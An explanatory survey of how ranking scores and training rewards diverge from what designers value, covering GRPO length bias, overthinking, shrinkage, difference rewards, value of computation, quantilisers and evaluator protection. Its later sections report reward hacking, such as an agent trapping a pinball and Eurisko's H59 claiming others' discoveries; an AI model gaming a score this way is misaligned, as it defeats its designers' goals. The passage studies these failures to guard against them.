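When Graves's network predicted Wikipedia text, the extra computation steps barely improved accuracy. The network used them mainly at spaces and punctuation, and used none on random ID numbers, although its prediction error there was high. More steps don't make a random number easier to predict, so a network penalised for time gains nothing by using them on noise, whereas one rewarded for prediction error would gain from attending to noise.

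### Why answers grow longer during training

Reasoning models spend extra computation by writing more tokens before the final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on example answers, wrote longer responses as training went on. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of this growth came from the training formula, though many people had taken it as a sign that the model was learning to reflect.

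That formula is GRPO, in which an answer's advantage *A*ᵢ is positive if it is right and negative if it is wrong. If we leave out its limit on the size of updates, answer *i* changes the model in proportion to

(*A*ᵢ / |*o*ᵢ|) × Σₜ ∇ log π(*o*ᵢ,ₜ),

where |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer and π(*o*ᵢ,ₜ) is the probability the model gave to token *t*. A positive factor in front makes the tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Because GRPO divides by length, a long answer has a small factor.

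Suppose a model has made a mistake from which it won't recover, so its advantage is −1 whatever it writes next. It can stop at 200 tokens or continue to 2,000. Without the division by length, both endings have a factor of −1, and on average training favours neither. With the division, the factors are −0.005 and −0.0005. Training discourages the short ending ten times as strongly, so the model learns to ramble. If the answer will be right and the advantage is +1, the factors are +0.005 and +0.0005, so the model learns to be brief.

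*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that difficult training questions make answers longer until the model can solve most of them, because they produce more wrong answers. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Before the division by length, seven wrong answers have the same total weight as one right one.

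Liu and colleagues tested the effect by replacing the length with a constant. They also removed the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each version. Responses got longer as the reward rose under both, so some of the growth may reflect better reasoning. But once the reward was rising more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO and largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers, with no overall loss of accuracy.

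*RL in Name Only?* (2025), which uses a different training method, reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

The bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an earlier method, and found that all five divided by length even though PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text has the same length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models write longer answers without becoming more accurate.

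Removing the standard deviation from GRPO changes how training divides its effort among questions. With eight answers per question, the sizes of the GRPO advantages add up to 8 if half the answers are right and to 5.3 if only one is, so the harder question gets 66% as much weight as the easier one. Without the standard deviation, it gets 44%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the developer wants the model to practise problems it rarely solves.

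Phrases that look like reflection, such as "wait" and "aha", are also a poor guide to accuracy. Liu and colleagues found them in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. R1-Zero used them more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

### How much of the reasoning helps?

Reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial questions, for a marginal gain, according to work cited in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The survey also reports that accuracy often rises with length and then falls, and that wrong answers are often longer than right ones. The last finding doesn't show that length causes mistakes, because hard problems make answers both longer and less accurate.

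A better test is to follow one chain of reasoning and check what the model would answer at different points. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) did this and found that a noticeable number of chains moved from a correct answer to a wrong one. Chains also typically continued well past the point where the answer was first correct.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured excess reasoning in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With their full reasoning chains, the models averaged 71.78% accuracy and 8,281 thinking tokens. The study sampled 16 answers at each of a series of points along every chain and used them to set a reference position. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after this position, with averages for individual models ranging from 41.1% to 74.4%.

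These measures rely on hindsight, and the first correct answer in a chain can be a lucky guess. A model that guessed independently at random among four options at ten points in its chain would be right at least once 94% of the time. The chain would then appear to continue after the problem was solved, even though the model was only guessing.

### Penalties, budgets and stopping rules

If a developer subtracts a small amount from the reward for every token, brevity becomes the proxy for efficient reasoning. *EFRame* (2025) points out that this fails in GRPO when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because only length then distinguishes them. Suppose four wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens. Their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A right answer in a group where half are right has an advantage of 1,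 so the shortest wrong answer is reinforced more strongly.

A smaller penalty wouldn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks with the penalty. Under Dr. GRPO, the shortest answer's advantage would be only 0.15, and a smaller penalty would reduce it further. *EFRame* treats length rewards as misleading even when every answer is right, and uses right-or-wrong rewards where it can. That seems too strict if the developer is paying for tokens and the shorter answer is just as good.

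Another option is to give each problem a budget that depends on its estimated difficulty. *CODA* (2026) does this and compares its 8-billion-parameter model's answers to simple word problems with those of a GRPO model of the same size. In one problem, a boy finds 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps, and the task is to work out how many more wrappers than caps he found. The problem also includes an irrelevant detail, how many he has in his collection. The GRPO model often restated such problems and discussed irrelevant details, while the CODA model typically went straight to the calculation.

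Estimated difficulty can mislead in the same way as the scores for choosing training examples. If a developer estimates it from the success rate, a question with an error in its answer key looks extremely hard and gets the largest budget. Setting one budget per question also ignores differences between attempts. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers* found that overthinking varied between chains from the same model on the same question, so a budget that suits one attempt may cut off another.

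*When2Think* (2026) trains a model to decide whether to think before answering. Among correct answers, those with thinking used more tokens than those without. The paper interprets this as overthinking, but the model may have chosen to think about the harder questions.

Stopping rules based on confidence can adapt to each attempt. One possible rule would sample 16 short answers after every 256 tokens of reasoning and stop when 15 of them agree. This rule uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, so a model that makes the same early mistake every time would stop before it could correct it. If each short answer takes 20 tokens, one check takes 320, more than the reasoning between checks. A developer therefore has to count those tokens when comparing the rule with the 71.78% accuracy that the six models reached at full length.

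None of these controls specifies how a model should use its tokens differently. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study of "underthinking", in which models abandon promising lines of reasoning too soon. On difficult benchmarks, wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between ideas 418% more often. Each attempt within such an overlong response may be too short, so a penalty on total length could make the model give up on each one even sooner.

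## Which general design methods keep scores tied to importance?

Length penalties, balancing losses and registers each repair a fault in one kind of model. Other methods apply to almost any system that ranks items by a score, including the program with 1,000 memories. Each corrects only one fault, so a designer has to know what is wrong with a score before choosing a method.

### Correcting for unequal noise

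If a system applies one cutoff to scores of unequal reliability, it favours the items it measures worst, as in the two-class example. The standard correction, called shrinkage, moves each score towards the average of its class and moves noisy scores further:

corrected score = average + (score − average) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

In the two-class example, both averages are zero, and the last factor is 0.8 for the precisely measured class and 0.2 for the noisy one. The correction lowers the average score of the chosen items from 3.34 to 2.67 in the precise class and from 4.04 to 0.81 in the noisy one, so the precise class now scores higher.

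If the system fills the same number of places by corrected score, about 900 go to the precise class and 36 to the noisy one, the reverse of the original split. The average importance of the selected items nearly doubles.

Scores based on success rates need a similar correction, because a rate from one attempt is much less reliable than a rate from 50. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, estimate the value of an option that succeeded in *s* of *n* simulations as

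(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

which is the average of the possible success rates if all rates from 0 to 1 were equally likely at the start. A memory that helped the only time the program opened it gets 0.67 instead of 1. One that helped 45 times out of 50 gets 0.88 instead of 0.90, so it now ranks higher.

To use shrinkage, the designer must know the average importance of each class, how much importance varies within it, and how noisy its scores are. The designer can estimate the noise by scoring the same items twice. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the error is half the variance of the difference between the scores, and subtracting it from the variance of the scores leaves the variance of importance. But this method counts an error that recurs in both scores as importance. For example, if a nightly backup opens the same memories every night, their access counts will be high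 both times.

Shrinkage can't change the ranking when all items belong to one class with equally noisy scores, and it can't add anything that the score omits. Shrinking scores by a fixed factor also fails when the errors have heavy tails, which is the condition that decides how badly selection goes wrong in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis. Suppose importance is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with a scale of 1. A score of 10 then implies an expected importance of about 0.2, and a score of 20 only about 0.1, so the designer would have to treat the highest scores as probable errors.

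Shrinkage has another drawback for a system that is still learning. It pulls the scores of rarely tried items towards the average, which may keep those items out of the top places and prevent the system from learning their value.

### Paying for contribution

Shrinkage doesn't help with a rule like Eurisko's H59, whose credit was high because it claimed other rules' discoveries. In the late 1990s David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a reward that depends on what would have happened without a component. If G(*z*) is the performance of the whole system when its components act as in *z*, component *i* receives

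G(*z*) − G(*z* without *i*).

Suppose place A holds 12 units of value and place B holds 3. One searcher can collect up to 6 units at A or all 3 at B. Three searchers are at A, where together they find all 12 units, and one of them considers moving to B.

| Reward for the third searcher | Stay at A | Move to B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of what its place yields | 4 | 3 |
| Total for the whole system | 12 | 15 |
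| Difference reward | 0 | 3 |

Splitting the reward equally keeps all three searchers at A, although the third adds nothing there. The move would raise both the system's total and the searcher's difference reward. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general reason, which is that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the component's own action. An action that raises the component's reward therefore raises the system's performance by the same amount.

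The total has the same property, but a component in a large system can hardly learn from it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a test in which 168 agents each choose a night to visit a bar. If every agent receives the total as its reward, that reward also varies with the choices of the 167 others, and the subtraction removes much of this variation.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports results from the bar problem, averaged over 50 runs. Agents that received the total eventually reached the best outcome, but agents with the difference reward reached it far sooner. When the agents divided the total among themselves in the conventional way, performance was poor and got worse over time. In a typical case after 2,000 steps, the average total was 3.25 with divided rewards, 6.01 with the shared total, and higher still with the difference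 reward.

The designer needs a measure of the whole system's performance. Each component's reward is based on its contribution to that measure, so any faults in the measure also affect the reward. The designer must also work out what would have happened without each component. A formula gives the answer in the bar problem, but the program with 1,000 memories might have to solve a task 1,000 more times, leaving out a different memory each time.

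The comparison is also artificial because the other components might react if one were really removed. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) stresses that the removal is purely fictional and ignores the system's dynamics.

Removing one component at a time also misjudges items whose values depend on each other. Two memories of the same repair each get a reward of zero, because the program still has the other when one is removed. If two memories are useful only together, removing either loses the whole benefit, so each gets full credit. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert) also describes a variant, the Aristocrat utility, which compares a component's action with its average action instead of with its absence. That variant can be easier to learn from, but the designer has to estimate the average.

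### Paying only for effort that could change a decision

Difference rewards judge a component after it has acted. To decide what to work on next, a system needs to estimate the benefit in advance. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each step of a search as a decision with its own value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition of this value of computation:

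VOC(*c*, *b*) = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computation.

The improvement is what the system gains by performing computation *c* with beliefs *b* and then continuing optimally. The cost covers *c* and any further computations. When no computation has positive value, the system should stop computing and act.

For a single step that examines a rival to the current best option, Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper first published in 1990, calculates the expected benefit as

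∫ *p*(*x*)(*x* − α) d*x*, for *x* from α to infinity,

where α is the value of the current best option and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the rival's estimated value after the step. Results below α add nothing, because the system would keep its current choice. By this standard, looking at a noisy television is worthless if no picture on it could change what the robot does.

Suppose a program can choose an option with a known value of 0.60 or a new option whose success rate it doesn't know. Each simulation of the new option lowers the program's payoff by 0.005. Under Hay and colleagues' formula, the new option's estimated value starts at 0.50. A successful simulation raises it to 0.67 and a failed one lowers it to 0.33, and the two results are equally likely. After a success, the program would switch to the new option, for an expected gain of 0.067. The expected benefit of simulating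 is half that, 0.033, which is more than 0.005, so the program should run the simulation.

If the known option is worth 0.70, one success is no longer enough to change the decision. The first simulation has no benefit by itself, so a program that looks only one step ahead stops. But two successes in a row would raise the new option's estimated value to 0.75. This happens with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, for an expected gain of 0.017. The second simulation is needed only if the first succeeds, so the expected penalty for simulating is 0.0075. The two steps together therefore have a net value of about 0.009.

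Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule would perform a computation, the best possible policy would too. The rule therefore never continues for too long, though it often stops too early. They also prove that the best policy for a choice like this one performs at most λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 simulations, where λ is the value of the known option and *c* is the penalty for each simulation. With λ = 0.70 and *c* = 0.005, the limit is 39.

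Another of their results applies to any system that ranks items by fixed scores. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. The system can check option 1 or option 2 before choosing.

| Known value of option 3 | Benefit of checking option 1 | Benefit of checking option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

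When option 3 is worth 0, option 2 remains the best choice even if it turns out to be worth only 0.25, so checking it can't help. When option 3 is worth 1, the system could switch to it. Which check is better therefore depends on option 3, which neither check examines, so no score given to options 1 and 2 separately can rank them correctly in both cases.

The value of computation has worked well in a board game. Russell's Othello program played against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead, with both sides using the same formula to evaluate positions:

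| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins, Russell's program | Wins, alpha-beta | Positions, Russell's program | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6 the program won more games while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. Eight games are too few to establish how much better it played, but the reduction in positions is too large to be luck. Time must have fallen by less, because the program also had to calculate the value of each step. It looked only one step ahead, an approach that Russell and Wefald had already shown to be untenable in general.

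Othello has clear rules and a fixed set of moves, and Russell had statistics on how much further search typically changed an evaluation. Few learning systems can predict the results of their own computations so well. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) lists some approximations to the exact value, which is intractable in general. One compares each option only with its best alternative but allows for several steps of computation. That would solve the example with the known value of 0.70, because both simulations concern the same option.

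### Stopping before the goal suffers

Shrinkage, difference rewards and the value of computation are all meant to improve the score. A designer can instead accept a flawed score and limit how hard the system optimises it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues worked out when to stop training.

The experiments used small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. Each experiment trained policies on a proxy for the true reward, with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

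They explain this geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes it a point in a space with flat boundaries. Each reward function is a direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a boundary, then slides it along the boundary. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the movement before the boundary raises both, but sliding along the boundary can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

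Suppose the designer knows that the angle between them is at most θ. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction.

With θ = 30 degrees, this means stopping when a step gains less than half as much proxy reward as a step of the same length in the proxy's own direction. Beyond that point, reward would start to fall under at least one reward function within 30 degrees of the proxy.

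In the earlier example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, the angle between the proxy and the true value is 45 degrees. With θ = 45, the rule stops the system where the total peaks, at 20. If the designer sets θ to 30, the system goes too far, and if θ is 60, it stops too soon. The total ends at 19.3 in both cases. Without a stopping rule, it ends at 14.14.

The rule prevented the decline in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This happens because it has to stop before any possible true reward within the angle starts to decline, even though most of them would still be rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

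The guarantee also requires that the angle between the true reward and the proxy be no larger than the designer assumed. If it is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A designer can estimate the angle by measuring the true reward on some policies, for example with expert judges. In large environments, estimating how often a policy takes each action can also take a lot of resources and give noisy results.

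### Choosing at random from near the top

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, the quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm that the proxy overlooks can't grow by more than the same factor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the bound as 10 times the expected harm under the base distribution for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

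Suppose one of the 1,000 memories is an advertiser's page that has the highest score and does 100 units of harm each time the program opens it. If the program opens one memory at random per task, the expected harm is 0.1 units per task. If it always opens the top-scoring memory, the harm is 100 units per task. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 100 opens the page once in 100 tasks on average, so its expected harm is 1 unit per task, ten times that of picking from all 1,000.

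The drawback is that the program passes over some of the best items. In the equal-noise example, replacing the top 1% with the same number of items drawn at random from the top 10% lowers average importance from 1.88 to 1.24. Drawing at random has little benefit when the errors are normal and independent.

The bound applies to one choice at a time. If harm requires two particular memories from two separate draws, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 can make each ten times as likely and the pair 100 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

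In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilisation in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise this reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers learned to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy.

The quantilisers beat the agents that maximised the proxy in all three tasks, but they mostly failed to beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations. With the hopping robot, a quantiliser that used the top 1% did substantially better than imitation. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

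That guarantee holds if the proxy may overrate actions but can underrate them only by a limited amount, and if it doesn't overrate the demonstrations too much on average. When the proxy can underrate actions without limit, Carey shows that quantilisers may have a worse guarantee than either imitation or maximisation. A score based on past use can badly underrate a memory that the program has never opened, so the guarantee may well not apply to a system that allocates attention.

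### Reserving places for random choice

A quantiliser never picks from below its cutoff, so its picks can't show that a low-ranked item is important. A random reserve addresses this by setting aside part of the budget for items chosen regardless of score. These picks serve as the random audits that separate feedback from real differences, and they give every item the positive chance of selection that inverse-probability weighting needs.

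The immediate loss is modest. If the system in the equal-noise example gives 100 of its 1,000 places to random items, the average importance of everything it processes falls from 1.88 to about 1.72. The drop is less than a tenth because the random items replace the lowest-ranked of the chosen items.

How the system draws the random items affects how long it takes to cover them all. Suppose the program with 1,000 memories uses one of its ten places for a random memory from the 991 outside the top nine, and the ranking doesn't change. If it picks from all 991 for every task, it repeats some and needs about 7,400 tasks on average to open them all. If it shuffles them and works through the list, it needs 991 tasks.

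Even random choice may be too slow. If one memory in a thousand describes a rare fault, the program will probably not open it during the task that needs it. When the program opens that memory during another task, it will record a failure, and the memory's score will fall further. Random choice is also dangerous if trying a bad item does real damage, as it can in a system that chooses actions rather than memories.

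### Using several scores

A system can also divide its places among several scores. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), a commentary on John and colleagues' article, argues that a varied and changing set of proxies limits the harm any one of them can do. Its example is the brain, where separate circuits pursue food, water and mates. Each goal is a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness, and together they approximate it better when they stay in balance than when one dominates, as in addiction.

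They also stress that the members of such a set need time apart, because constant communication tends to make everyone's ideas alike. In one experiment they cite, groups did better when people worked on a problem alone before combining their solutions. These examples make the argument plausible, but Kurth-Nelson and colleagues do not test it on a system that ranks items by scores.

The benefit of using several scores depends on how the system combines them. Suppose the system uses five scores to fill ten places with pages, and advertisers learn to inflate one score without limit. If the system adds up the scores, the advertisers' pages can take all ten places. If each score fills two places of its own, those pages can take only two.

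But scores that share an error fail together. The equal-noise example shows how much this matters if the system averages several equally noisy scores and keeps the top 1%:

| Scores averaged | Correlation between errors | Average importance of chosen items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.54 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.88 |

Perfect measurement would give the selected items an average importance of 2.67. If the scores' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of extra scores can raise that average above 2.18, because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between scores. Reserving separate places for each score doesn't help with a shared error either, since that error favors the same items under every score.

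Scores that all come from the same records are likely to share errors. For example, a program might record how many times it opened a memory, how recently it did so and how many successes followed, but all three scores will be low for a memory it has never opened, even if that memory is important. A score based on the memory's text would add more than another score from the same records, even if it were less accurate, because its errors would have a different cause.

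### Protecting the evaluator

All these methods assume that the system can't change its own scores. In Eurisko, Lenat met this requirement by protecting part of the program so that the heuristics couldn't modify it. A designer can do the same by running the evaluator as a separate program and denying the learner permission to write to the evaluator's records.

This prevents a rule from adding its name to someone else's discovery, but a learner can also get a high score by doing what the evaluator measures. In the pinball game that Carey used, an agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely and collect points. The game counted every point correctly, so protecting the counter better would not have helped.

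*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats such behaviour as the expected result when an evaluation covers only part of what the designer values. In theory, designers have little hope of finding a proxy that rules it out in advance. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and others that, in any environment and for any true reward, only a trivial proxy can be guaranteed unhackable. A designer can subtract points for time the ball spends trapped between the bumpers, but only after someone notices the problem by watching the game as well as the score.
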